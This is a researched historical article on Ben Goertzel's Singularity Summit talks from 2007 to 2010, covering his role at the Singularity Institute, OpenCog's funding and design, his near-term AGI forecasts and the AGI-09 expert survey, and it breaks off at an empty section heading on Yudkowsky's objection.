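# Ben Goertzel's Singularity Summit talks on OpenCog and near-term AGI, 2007–2012

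## The Singularity Summits and Goertzel's role at the Singularity Institute

The Singularity Summit was an annual public conference on artificial intelligence and other technologies that might transform human life. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small American non-profit, ran it from 2006 to 2012. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who had moved into AI research and business, spoke at every Summit from 2007 to 2010. He told audiences that human-level AI could arrive within about ten years if society tried hard, and he presented his open-source software project, OpenCog, as a route to it. For part of that time he held the title of Director of Research at the Institute, although he rejected its central belief about how dangerous such a project would be.

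### The Summits and their vocabulary

According to Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Institute in 2000. In February 2006 it completed a $200,000 fundraising drive, in which the PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel matched donations up to $100,000. One stated use of the money was a Singularity Summit at Stanford University. The summit took place on 13 May 2006, with Thiel as moderator, the inventor Ray Kurzweil as keynote speaker and eleven others on the programme. The Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a short history with an index of the talks, lists the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel as the conference's founders. The conference stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area until 2008 and then alternated between there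 and New York.

MIRI puts the usual attendance at over 800, but the counts for individual years vary. Wikipedia gives 1,300 for the first Summit. In *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (2007), a report for Reason magazine, Bailey counted about 600 people at the second. The organisers expected over 800 in 2012, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Singularity Summit 2012* (2012), but MIRI's *November 2012 Newsletter* (2012) later reported "over 600".

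The Institute wanted a public debate about advanced AI before anyone had built it. Its announcement for 2007, which the IBM researcher Modha (2007) reproduced in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, advertised 17 speakers and described "a window of opportunity to shape how we develop advanced artificial intelligence". The Institute also invited people who disagreed with it. Bailey heard Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, point out in 2007 that neither world economic growth nor life expectancy showed signs of accelerating. Looking back over his own invitations, Goertzel (2010) praised the Institute for consistently giving a platform to speakers whose views differed strongly from those of its own community.

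All the talks use the terms narrow AI and artificial general intelligence (AGI). Narrow AI is AI for one kind of task, such as playing chess. AGI is AI that can pursue many kinds of goals in many settings and carry what it learns from one to another. Goertzel made this distinction in a 2007 interview, *Ben Goertzel* (Nason, 2007). Many AI researchers disputed his further claim that nearly the whole field was doing narrow AI and that nobody would reach AGI by solving many small problems and combining the solutions. If he was right, steady progress in mainstream AI was little evidence of how near AGI was, and a small team with the right overall design might get there first.

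The Singularity is the point at which machines more intelligent than humans begin to change the world faster than people can foresee. This use of the word comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, who found he could not write convincingly about a future with such minds in it. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed the idea of an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which an AI improves its own intelligence and so becomes better at improving it. According to Bailey, Yudkowsky told the 2007 audience that these two ideas belonged to separate schools of thought that supported but did not require each other. The third school was Kurzweil's, based on the exponential growth of information technology.

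The Institute's own cause was Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's term for AI whose design keeps its goals good for humanity even as it improves itself. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* considers global regulation as an alternative, but argues that a restrictive treaty would be very hard to enforce given AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it, which left safe design as the main hope.

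### Goertzel's work up to 2007

Goertzel had a doctorate in mathematics from Temple University and had held university posts in the United States, New Zealand and Australia. He had already built one AI company, Webmind, which grew to more than 120 employees but was, he later said, well funded only "for a brief period". His next company, Novamente, set out to build an AGI and, as he told Nason, paid its bills from 2001 to 2006 with consulting work in fields including bioinformatics and computational finance. Early in 2007 it turned to AI characters for online virtual worlds, partly because he thought such worlds were a good place to teach a young AGI. He also ran Biomind, which licensed software for analysing biological data to American public health agencies. With Cassio Pennachin, the other chief architect of Novamente's system, he edited *Artificial General Intelligence* (2006), which helped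 give the field its name and included a chapter by Yudkowsky. Goertzel was also preparing an academic conference series on AGI, whose first meeting took place in Memphis in March 2008 with 49 papers. His fellow lead organiser there, Bruce Klein, also helped run that year's Singularity Summit.

### Director of Research

Goertzel was the Institute's Director of Research by 20 October 2007, the date of Nason's interview. Three years later he remembered taking the title while the Institute was helping to fund OpenCog. He probably took it before the funding began, since in the interview OpenCog was still a project that he and the Institute had "been considering". He gave Nason two reasons for his association with the Institute. Novamente was "first and foremost concerned with making the AGI", and he thought somebody should concentrate on how to make AGI beneficial once it existed, as the Institute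 did. He also thought the Institute was the right body to guide open-source AGI tools, because releasing them raised the ethical questions it had been set up to explore.

Goertzel's job was much smaller than Nason's introduction suggested. Nason had described him as responsible for the direction of the Institute's whole research division, but in an online comment of August 2008, Goertzel explained that the Institute had invited him to develop "a separate AGI research programme" that would complement Yudkowsky's and still fit the Institute's mission. He and Yudkowsky had not been working closely together, and his main work so far had been developing OpenCog. In 2010 he recalled that he "never actually directed any research there apart from OpenCog". Other people directed the rest, and occasional talk of working in a more unified way had no result. He did not complain about this and thought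 it ordinary for a small start-up organisation.

For a year or more, the Institute ran two research programmes at once. Yudkowsky worked on the theory of how to make an AI's goals safe, and Goertzel wrote software that he hoped would become an AGI.

### Who paid for OpenCog

The Singularity Institute's *February 2008 Update* (2008) announced OpenCog to supporters as a long-term initiative that the Institute sponsored and Goertzel led. David Hart, the Institute's Director of Open Source Projects, managed it with him. OpenCog was meant to give researchers a common platform for building AI programs and combining them.

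*The Open Cognition Project*, the front page of OpenCog's wiki, lists the Institute and Novamente as founding sponsors. The Institute was a major source of funding, and from January 2008 it paid for a full-time systems engineer, Gustavo Gama, and a part-time AI developer, Joel Pitt. Novamente was a major source of staff and other resources, and OpenCog's first code came from its proprietary system. Volunteers also did some of the work.

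Google's Summer of Code, which gives students a stipend to work on open-source software, funded 11 students in 2008 to work on OpenCog and a sister project for biology, according to Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008). One student spent the summer moving Novamente's probabilistic reasoning code into the open-source version. The Institute was the official mentoring organisation that year and again in 2009, when the announcement appeared on Open Hub and the stipend was $4,500 for three months.

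This funding was far below what Goertzel thought the job needed. In his August 2008 comment he called $10 million a year for a decade "ample" and said that $1.5 million a year might be enough if the team was careful and not too unlucky. He wrote that neither Novamente nor OpenCog had ever had adequate funding, and that he had assumed adequate funding in every projection he could recall making about his own work. That assumption matters for judging his forecasts, because the Institute's direct contribution in early 2008 was the pay of one and a half programmers.

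The Summits were of some practical use to OpenCog. The project held a developers' meeting at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View in October 2008, the month of that year's Summit. According to the wiki, interest from the Summit raised attendance to 30.

The Singularity Institute feared badly designed AGI but was now funding an open attempt to build one, and it addressed this concern in its February 2008 update. It wrote that OpenCog's early capabilities would "fall extremely short of AGI", so the deeper ethical problems would arise in practice only later, even if the project went very well. It also cited a forthcoming paper by Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin, who held that a broad community of developers could provide oversight that a small, closed team could not. The Institute did not adopt that view. It noted "obvious risks" in open-source development as a system's intelligence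 rose, and left the question for discussion at the Memphis conference.

### The end of the post

The arrangement depended heavily on Tyler Emerson, the Institute's executive director. Goertzel recalled that the relationship between the Institute and OpenCog "diminished substantially" when Emerson handed the leadership to Michael Vassar. The Institute then decided that OpenCog was no longer within its focus. "After a bit of delay", Goertzel gave up his title, which no longer matched anything he did.

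He did not date these steps, but other records narrow them down. In *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, Modha (2009) thanked Emerson as one of the organisers of the October 2008 Summit, and Vassar opened the October 2009 Summit. A biography in UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, written between the first and second AGI conferences, still lists Goertzel as Director of Research. He had stepped down by October 2010, when he wrote that he remained an adviser to the Institute and that this was "going great". He therefore most likely stepped down in 2009 or the first part of 2010. The biography accompanying Dambrot's (2011) interview, *Dr. Ben Goertzel on Artificial General Intelligence, Transhumanism and Open Source*, still listed him as an adviser in June 2011. By then he had published his essay against what he called the Institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI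 without a proven Friendly design will very probably end the human race.

People on the Institute's side later played down the appointment. One of them, who referred to the Institute as "us" in an online argument, objected to calling Goertzel a former researcher there. This person said that Goertzel had never received a salary and had long opposed the Institute's ideas, and that Emerson had at one point thought it would be good to fund a project of Goertzel's, "but that's it". In another remark, someone on that side listed the appointment among the Institute's attempts to look more credible, in this case by adding a professor, and said that nothing had changed as a result.

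The two accounts are mostly consistent. Goertzel never claimed to have drawn a salary, and the Institute's money for OpenCog went at least partly to Gama and Pitt. But "that's it" is too dismissive, because the Institute had presented Goertzel to its own supporters as its Director of Research and the leader of a project it was sponsoring. The later account does establish that the title was not an endorsement. When Goertzel told a Summit audience how soon AGI might come, he was giving his own opinion, not the Institute's.

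### The talks and what survives of them

Goertzel was not on the programme of the first Summit. In 2009 he mentioned from the stage a talk of 2006 with the title "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", but he gave that one elsewhere. His Summit appearances were these:

| Year | Place | Talk | Surviving record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Palace of Fine Arts Theatre, San Francisco, 8–9 September | "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try"; also a panel with Neil Jacobstein and Paul Saffo | Video, audio and transcript of the talk; audio of the panel |
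| 2008 | Montgomery Theater, San Jose, 25 October | "OpenCog — an open source AGI project" | Video and audio |
| 2009 | 92nd Street Y, New York, October | "Pathways to beneficial artificial general intelligence" | Video and audio; an attendee's live notes |
| 2010 | Hyatt Regency, San Francisco, 14–15 August | "AI against aging"; also a panel on narrow and general intelligence with John Tooby, Yudkowsky and Shane Legg | Video and audio of the talk; audio of the panel |

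MIRI's index links to the audio and the 2007 transcript, and the *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* has the video links. A volunteer reported on that list that a transcript of the 2009 talk was finished by 30 January 2012, but MIRI's index doesn't link to one. The live notes on the 2009 talk come from a blogger for The New Atlantis (2009), who was amused by Goertzel's long hair and jeans and not inclined to flatter him.

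Goertzel gave no talk at the Institute's 2011 and 2012 Summits. MIRI's index doesn't list him for either year, and *The Complete 2011 Singularity Summit Video Collection* (Danaylov, 2011) doesn't list him either.

The local branch of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation that Goertzel chaired, hosted a separate event in Melbourne under the same name. The organisers' notice for August 2011, *The Future of Technology* (2011), lists two talks by Goertzel, "AI Roadmaps" and "Artificial General Intelligence". It gives the previous year's audience as over a hundred but does not name that year's speakers. An earlier version of the 2011 programme, which Josling (2011) posted in *Last day for early bird tickets for SIngularity Summit Australia*, had "AI Against Aging", the title of his 2010 San Francisco talk, in place of "AI Roadmaps". These advance notices are evidence that he was invited, but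 not of what he said. Goertzel is not among the speakers whom the coordinator, Ford (2012), announced in *Singularity Summit* for the Melbourne event of August 2012.

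## The 2007 talk: a positive Singularity in nine years

In September 2007 Goertzel told the second Singularity Summit that a positive Singularity was possible in nine years "if we really, really try". He used "positive" to mean that it turns out well for humans and other sentient beings. The talk updated one he gave in 2006, "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity". He later turned the 2006 talk into an essay that gives the general argument for the forecast, and reprinted it in the book *Ten Years to the Singularity If We Really Really Try* (Goertzel, 2014). Reports on the 2007 talk were mostly about its proposal to raise a young AI in an online virtual world.

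### The date

Ten years from 2006 and nine years from 2007 both give 2016. Goertzel implied the same year at the 2009 Summit, where The New Atlantis recorded him saying he had seven years left. His 2010 essay dates the original talk differently, but UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (2007), published two weeks after the 2007 Summit, puts it "about a year ago", which fits 2006.

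The forecast was less firm than the steady countdown suggests. Goertzel (2007) gave three other dates in "The Role of AGI in Cybernetic Immortality", an article from the first quarter of that year. He wrote that computer science could quite possibly produce powerful AGI by 2020 with a concerted funding effort, which he said the field did not have. His own Novamente project might do it in five years, by about 2012, if it got enough money and everything went right. He expected copying the human brain to take until around 2040. He admitted that 2020 would seem arbitrary, and added that it "has a nice ring to it". He also thought it much easier to predict what would happen than when, since even Microsoft couldn't say how long its next version of Windows would take.

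Within about a year, Goertzel had offered 2012, 2016 and 2020 as dates for closely related events, all conditional on proper funding. The Summit talk's title was bolder than the 2020 date, because a Singularity requires AGI and then enough time for it to transform the world.

### Why he thought a small team could do it

Goertzel's essay used two stories to argue that effort could bring the date much closer. In 1939 George Dantzig, a graduate student at Berkeley, came late to a statistics class and solved two well-known unsolved problems that he had copied off the blackboard and mistaken for homework. By analogy, AGI's reputation for difficulty may keep capable people from trying. The other story was the Manhattan Project, in which the United States built atomic bombs in about three years during the Second World War, once its government decided the matter was urgent.

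Neither story is much evidence about AGI. Both are successes chosen in hindsight, and plenty of confident people have worked hard on famous problems and failed. The Manhattan Project also began after physicists had discovered nuclear fission and had a fair idea of how a bomb would work, whereas nobody in 2006 had a comparable theory of intelligence.

Goertzel expected AI to bring about the Singularity before nanotechnology or biotechnology could. In the 2007 article, he also suggested that an early AGI could speed up other research by helping people map the brain and build better hardware.

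In the same article, he explained why he didn't want to copy the brain. He accepted that copying was safer, because a machine that reproduced what the brain does would be intelligent, though it would have to be a quantum computer if the brain turned out to exploit quantum effects. But he thought neuroscientists did not understand higher-level thought at all, and that waiting for them would take decades. Basing a design on computer science, with cognitive science as inspiration, could be much faster, but it might fail because "maybe we're not smart enough".

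Goertzel also did not expect one elegant algorithm to produce intelligence by itself. He told UgoTrade that Novamente's software used methods resembling genetic algorithms, but only in combination with other methods. Genetic algorithms vary a population of candidate solutions and keep the best. UgoTrade's writer gathered from an earlier talk by Goertzel at Google that, used alone, they run into a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of candidates grows too fast to search.

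If researchers could not work from the brain or rely on a single algorithm, they had to combine many known methods in the right overall design. Goertzel thought a dozen well-funded people might be enough for that. The comparison with the Manhattan Project therefore fits the urgency of the work but not its staffing, since the Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people.

In early 2007 Novamente had only just got three people working full time on its software, well short of even a dozen. Goertzel put the software at "maybe 40 percent complete" after six years as a spare-time project. Customers such as the National Institutes of Health and US Army intelligence paid for parts of it that mined data or analysed language, but none would pay for a system that could understand itself. Goertzel told UgoTrade that an American professor in China might quickly have up to 20 first-rate researchers,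 while one at home would be writing grant applications to hire a handful of assistants.

The 40 per cent figure measures how much of the code had been written. Nobody knew whether the finished design would work, so the figure could not show how close the project was to AGI.

### Second Life as a nursery

Goertzel wanted his AI to learn as a child does, by acting in a world and dealing with people. In early 2007 his team was using a small simulated world, built on an open-source video game engine, in which a human teacher controlled one figure and the AI another. In the lessons, the AI played fetch, or the teacher hid an object to see if the AI remembered that it still existed.

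By the time of the Summit he wanted to move to public virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users move and talk through animated figures. Bailey heard him describe virtual babies or pets that users would enjoy playing with and teaching. Virtual worlds appealed to him partly because virtual bodies cost little. A few days later he told The Escapist (2007) that simulated robots were far more practical than physical ones, which still had trouble moving around and seeing. *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008), a summary by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), adds that virtual worlds would let AI researchers collaborate on a large scale.

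Goertzel's more original argument was that virtual worlds could supply an AI with many teachers. A laboratory can afford only a few, but Second Life had 3.4 million registered users by February 2007, and some of them would teach a virtual pet for fun. Goertzel also made this argument in a 2007 paper for the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, which Proulx (2007) summarised for students of cognitive science. His example in the paper was a flock of talking parrots spread over many virtual worlds. Each parrot would have its own memories but draw on shared knowledge, so whatever a user taught one parrot could help all the others.

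Novamente also had a business plan, and had just announced a partnership with the Electric Sheep Company to bring AI characters to virtual worlds. Goertzel suggested to UgoTrade that users might make small payments for extra knowledge for their pets, or pay to send a virtual baby to school, and that companies might hire virtual agents as staff. He thought about three quarters of the AI's processing could run on users' computers and the rest on central servers.

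Goertzel partly accepted the objection that Second Life was a crude place to learn about the physical world. He thought that experiments in artificial life had stalled because simulated worlds lacked realistic physics, chemistry and biology, but that the social side mattered more for AGI. According to Corwin (2007), in *More on the Singularity Summit 2007*, the IBM engineer Sam Adams told the same audience about a similar project, Joshua Blue, which attempted to develop a machine mind along the lines of a child's from infancy to about three. But IBM had put it on hold until it had better models, more powerful hardware and high-fidelity virtual worlds. Goertzel still called virtual worlds "absolutely critical" to AGI in IEET's *Intelligence and Empathy* (2008), the notes to a podcast interview from August that year.

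### Other forecasts at the Summits

Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., made a bolder prediction than Goertzel in 2007. Bailey quotes him as saying that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and "quite likely in less than five", and mentions no funding condition. Ray Kurzweil, speaking by video link, predicted that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have the computing power to simulate a human brain, and that AIs would exist before 2030. The entrepreneur Barney Pell reported a more cautious consensus among AI researchers that a machine able to do the jobs of high-school students would probably arrive within 100 years, though Corwin wasn't sure which researchers Pell meant.

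Kurzweil and Goertzel disagreed about the date of the Singularity and about what it depended on. Kurzweil extrapolated trends in computing, so his forecast didn't depend on any particular team, whereas Goertzel thought the date depended on whether somebody paid for the right project. An attendee's account of the 2008 Summit, *the singularity will go mainstream* (2008), notes that Kurzweil had taken the graphs from his book, many of which had stopped around 2002, and extended them to 2007. Vinge took a view similar to Kurzweil's that day, saying that hundreds of thousands of people were bringing the Singularity closer by improving their own fields, mostly without realising it. He had said in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) kept to that range.

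Even at the 2009 Singularity Summit, most of the audience thought ten years was too soon for AGI. When Itamar Arel of the University of Tennessee asked who expected it within a decade, about a fifth raised their hands, by The New Atlantis's estimate. Arel was surprised that there were so few. A blogger for Discover also reported that most of the audience disagreed with the ten-year figure.

### The survey at AGI-09

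Goertzel helped collect better evidence of what his colleagues thought. In March 2009 he and two co-authors surveyed 21 people at AGI-09, the second conference in a series he had helped start. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) presented the main results to a general audience. Eleven respondents were academics, six of them PhD students. Most of the others were researchers at independent AI organisations, technology organisations or large corporations, but there was also an administrator at a non-profit and a patent attorney. All but four respondents said they were actively doing AI research.

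The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones:

- passing the Turing test, by conversing well enough to be taken for a human
- solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, aged about eight
- doing scientific work of Nobel quality
- going beyond human intelligence

It also asked how the dates would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Because of a typing error, some respondents saw $1 billion instead, according to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a project that collects AI forecasts.

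AI Impacts lists the median dates for the Turing test alongside later surveys that asked about human-level AI or something close to it. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) polled participants at an Oxford conference. The 2023 survey in the collection had 1,714 respondents, recruited through major AI conferences and a journal.

| Survey | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
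|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford, 2011 | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

Goertzel's date of 2016 was therefore early even for AGI specialists, whose median answer gave a machine only a 10% chance of passing the Turing test by 2020. Some were more hopeful. A reader's 2010 blog post, also called *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, read the survey's chart as showing that 42% expected a machine to pass the test in ten to twenty years, and 38% expected one to match a third-grader in that time. The survey had 21 respondents, so the difference between those figures is about one person.

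Goertzel's forecast depended on funding, but most respondents doubted that a massive increase would help much, and AI Impacts reports that it moved their predicted dates by only a few years. Several thought it would slow the field down by turning researchers into fundraisers and administrators. They preferred modest grants to many groups over a crash programme like the Manhattan Project, and some pointed to the failure of Japan's well-funded Fifth Generation project in the 1980s. Goertzel and colleagues thought these doubts were probably sincere, since the respondents would have been the first to benefit from more money. Many respondents did come close to Goertzel's view of the team, saying that AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs from a few dedicated people.

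The survey's respondents were divided on whether the result would be good. The survey asked about the chance of a bad outcome for humanity if the first AI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company. Four of the 21 respondents put it above 60% in all three cases.

*How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), the academic paper on the survey, concluded that people should seriously consider the possibility of human-level AI in the near term. That is fair, but the survey can't show that AGI was near, because people who attend a conference on AGI are more likely than most to think it achievable. In a poll of academic AI researchers at a 2006 conference, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41% said that computers would need more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% said they never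 would.

### What became of the forecast

No AGI existed in 2016. That year's most famous AI was AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. It could only play Go. Goertzel's 2007 example of narrow AI, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, had the same limitation and could not play draughts or Go.

Voss's forecast had failed by the end of 2017. Goertzel's is harder to judge because he had said what would happen if people made a great effort. No sponsor gave his design anything like the $10 million a year for a decade that he had called ample. Society more broadly started trying late. Google bought DeepMind, whose founders had set out to build AGI, in 2014, and OpenAI started at the end of 2015. Whether the condition meant funding his design or a broader effort by society, nobody had met it for the full ten years.

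This protects the forecast from refutation but makes it less informative. "Really, really try" sets no threshold, so after any failure a defender can answer that people didn't try hard enough. The budget figure is better, because a rich donor could have tested it. None did, so the absence of AGI in 2016 is weak evidence against what Goertzel claimed, though it is stronger evidence against the impression an audience gets from a title that gives a number of years.

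His assumptions about how to build AGI are easier to test. The rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 came from large neural networks, which developers train on enormous amounts of text and then on tasks with feedback. By late 2026 these systems often finished software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they had proved mathematical theorems that had long been open. Goertzel had played down this approach. His two options in early 2007 were to emulate the brain or to design a mind from cognitive science and computer science, and large neural networks do neither. He was right that developers did not have to wait for neuroscientists to explain thought. But they also built these systems without hand-designing a combination of many methods and without raising them in a virtual world.

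He was partly right about the unpaid teachers. Millions of people did supply the knowledge, but by writing web pages and books for one another rather than by training pets. Goertzel and most of the AGI-09 respondents underestimated how much very large budgets would matter. A dozen people with $10 million a year could not have paid for the computing. The respondents' dates have held up better. Language models began to pass versions of the Turing test in 2025, between the respondents' median dates for a 10% and a 50% chance of that happening.

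People disagree about whether such models count as AGI. In March 2024, the blog post *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* still classed them as narrow AI, which is hard to defend now that one model can write software, discuss history and prove theorems. Goertzel also did not think anyone had reached human-level AGI by then. At a conference in Panama early that year, he said it was plausible within three to eight years, or between 2027 and 2032.

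## The talks of 2008 to 2010: OpenCog and its uses

At the October 2008 Summit in San Jose, Goertzel presented OpenCog as a series of increasingly advanced applications. According to *the singularity will go mainstream*, the series started with teaching virtual dogs to dance, then moved on to teaching virtual parrots to talk and nurturing virtual babies. The more advanced applications included virtual scientists that would read huge numbers of academic papers for a person.

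Each step was meant to produce something useful or entertaining long before the system reached human level, which mattered because the project had so little money. But the steps differ greatly in difficulty. A dancing dog only has to copy movements, while a scientist that can judge a paper needs most of what people mean by general intelligence, so success with dogs would be weak evidence that artificial scientists were close.

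Goertzel's team had working software for the first step. In a paper for the 2008 AGI conference in Memphis, he and his colleagues described how to teach a virtual dog in Second Life by example, reward and correction. To teach it to fetch, people acted out the trick. The software then searched for a short program that would reproduce the demonstration, combining ready-made actions such as walking to an object, picking it up and dropping it. The dog tried promising candidates, and the teacher's praise or criticism guided the search.

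The dog did learn from a few examples, but only in a limited way. The programmers had supplied the actions, and the dog received data from the virtual world identifying the objects around it.

### The design

Goertzel explained more of the thinking behind the software in a 2009 talk in New York titled "Pathways to Beneficial Artificial General Intelligence: Virtual Pets, Robot Children, Artificial Bioscientists, and Beyond". The New Atlantis noted that he went through the possible routes to AGI and called his own "integrative" because it combined them. He listed several kinds of memory: procedural (how to do things), episodic (events), sensory, declarative (facts), and attentional or intentional (what matters now, and what one is trying to do). He wanted to put them all in one knowledge base and "let the nodes and links grow".

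Goertzel described the design in an online book, *OpenCog Prime* (2008). The knowledge base, called the Atomspace, is a graph in which nodes stand for things, concepts, words or actions and links stand for relations between them. One link might record that dogs are animals. A link can also connect other links, so the graph can hold a statement about a statement, such as that Anna believes dogs are animals. Nodes and links, which are both called atoms, have numbers attached for how likely something is to be true, the confidence in that estimate, and how important the atom is at the moment.

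Several programs read and change this graph. Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) handle declarative knowledge by deriving new links from old ones. The simplest case is deduction, which goes from A to B and from B to C to reach a conclusion about A and C. Goertzel (2024), in *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence Given Highly Uncertain Term Probabilities*, gives the standard formula. In the usual notation, where P(C|A) is the probability that something is C given that it is A, it reads:

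P(C|A) = P(B|A) × P(C|B) + (1 − P(B|A)) × (P(C) − P(B) × P(C|B)) / (1 − P(B))

Suppose 80% of the animals with collars in a virtual park are dogs, and 90% of dogs chase balls. Dogs make up 20% of all the animals, and 30% of all the animals chase balls. What percentage of the animals with collars chase balls?

- Ball-chasing dogs make up 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 of all animals, which leaves 0.3 − 0.18 = 0.12 for ball-chasers of other species.
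- Other species make up 0.8 of all animals, so 0.12 / 0.8 = 0.15 of them chase balls.
- Among animals with collars, the dogs contribute 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the others 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03.

The answer of 0.75 assumes that, among dogs, wearing a collar has no bearing on chasing balls. Goertzel describes this as independence of A and C within B. The formula also requires independence outside B, among the animals that are not dogs. If the dogs with collars are mostly old and lazy, the true figure could be far lower, and no one could tell from the four input numbers. When animals with collars are rare enough, those numbers are compatible with any answer from 0 to 1.

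Goertzel admits that the assumption is crude, but points out that other probabilistic methods make similar ones. PLN's developers can also use another formula that treats concepts as round regions in a space of features, which gives 0.72 for the same example. He calls that assumption crude too, though arguably less so.

The formula also uses how common dogs and ball-chasers are in general, which depends on the context. Goertzel notes that "cat" is a more probable concept than "hydrogen atom" in everyday life but a less probable one in cosmic physics. A system with broad knowledge would have to infer most of these background probabilities, so errors in them would affect later conclusions.

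PLN attaches a confidence to each conclusion as well. When the background probabilities are very uncertain, Goertzel approximates this confidence by multiplying the confidences of the premises. A conclusion that depends on ten premises, each with a confidence of 0.9, then has a confidence of only about 0.35. Long chains of reasoning therefore become unreliable, and a large graph contains far more possible chains than any computer could try.

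For procedural knowledge, OpenCog uses MOSES (Meta-Optimizing Semantic Evolutionary Search), which Moshe Looks developed for his doctorate. MOSES searches for programs that do a given job well. It takes a simple program, rewrites it in a standard form to remove redundant parts, and produces many variants by changing different pieces. It scores the variants and starts again from the best. It can also build a statistical model of which changes work well together, whereas an ordinary genetic algorithm recombines them without such a model.

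Economic Attention Networks (ECAN) allocate the computer's time and memory with an artificial currency. Every atom has one balance for short-term importance, which affects how much processing it gets, and another for long-term importance, which affects whether it stays in memory. Atoms earn currency when they help the system reach a goal, pay rent while they hold its attention, and pass some of their importance to related atoms. When the dog's owner picks up a ball, importance can spread from "ball" to "fetch", and the system can start its reasoning there.

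### Cognitive synergy

In both PLN and MOSES, the number of possible inferences or programs grows much too fast to search. Goertzel's answer to this problem was cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that different learning and reasoning methods sharing one memory can help each other when one gets stuck.

Suppose MOSES has thousands of candidate programs for a new trick and can test only a few in the virtual world. PLN can use what the dog has learned from other tricks to estimate which candidates are worth testing. If PLN has too many chains of inference to follow, ECAN can limit it to the atoms that matter now. If PLN lacks a useful concept, MOSES can look for a pattern in the dog's experience and store it in the graph as a new node.

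This is a plausible reason for combining the methods, but they could also make each other worse. A bad estimate from PLN might lead MOSES to throw away the right program, and the dog would then never get the experience that would correct the estimate. A good test of whether the help outweighs the harm would give the combined system and its separate parts the same computing time on the same tasks, including tasks nobody had tuned them for. The Summit demonstrations were not tests of that kind.

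### The demonstrations of 2009

Goertzel spent a good part of the 2009 talk on the ambiguity of ordinary language, which he illustrated with a demonstration in Second Life. Two female avatars, which he said were controlled by Brazilian programmers, played with a dog. A shared scene can help a program understand an ambiguous sentence. If someone says "give it to her", the program can check who is nearby and what the dog is carrying.

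The New Atlantis's blogger thought this a "weirdly low-level problem" for such a grand title, and one that AI researchers had worked on from the beginning without solving. He waited for some new progress, but Goertzel turned to AI programs that had made important findings by processing scientific data, which the blogger dismissed as "old news". The blogger had used learning algorithms himself to identify school textbooks from lists full of errors. He also thought the argument was out of date, because the same argument had led AI researchers to give up their loftier aims for practical ones decades earlier.

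Khan, who was in the hall, wrote in *Singularity Summit 2009*, his notes for Discover, that much of the presentation was lost on him because he had never tried Second Life. After a passage on "ethical synergy", Goertzel ended by telling the audience what they could do to bring about the Singularity. He said OpenCog needed money and C++ programmers.

The blogger had a point about the evidence. Goertzel could reply that he was claiming only that one system with one memory could learn all the tasks, not that any single task was new. But the virtual dog and the scientific data analysis were separate applications, so people could not see one system learning both.

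### "AI against aging"

Goertzel's 2010 talk in San Francisco described using machine learning to analyse genetic data from unusually long-lived fruit flies. This was the nearest thing he had to the artificial scientist at the top of the staircase. The flies belonged to the biotechnology company Genescient and came from the laboratory of the evolutionary biologist Michael Rose. Rose had bred them by letting only older flies reproduce in each generation, which favoured flies that stayed healthy and fertile for longer. The novelist and physicist Gregory Benford had already talked at the 2009 summit about his new company, which planned to base longevity supplements on these "Methuselah flies". Goertzel also had a business interest in the subject, and by June 2011 Dambrot listed him as Genescient's chief technology officer.

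In Rose's published experiments, the long-lived flies lived roughly twice as long as the controls. Some accounts credit them with five times the normal lifespan, but a multiple that large probably depends on comparing them with unusually short-lived flies, such as lines he bred to develop and reproduce early. Doubling an animal's lifespan is still remarkable, but Rose did it by selective breeding, without AI.

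The machine learning came afterwards. In this kind of analysis, a program learns to tell long-lived flies from ordinary ones by their genetic data, and biologists then look at which genes it used. The program can find combinations of genes that matter together even when no single gene stands out. Researchers can then look for the human counterparts of those genes and for substances that affect them.

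The results are only leads. A fruit fly has about 14,000 protein-coding genes, and Rose had only a handful of separately bred lines, so some genes will differ between the two groups by chance. To find out whether a gene affects ageing, somebody has to alter it and see how long the flies live.

This was narrow AI by Goertzel's own definition. People chose the question, collected the data and decided the form of the answer. The software could not read a paper about flies, propose an experiment or apply its findings to another problem. It was useful to biologists, but the gap between the dancing dog and the virtual scientist had barely narrowed since 2008.

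### Yudkowsky's objection

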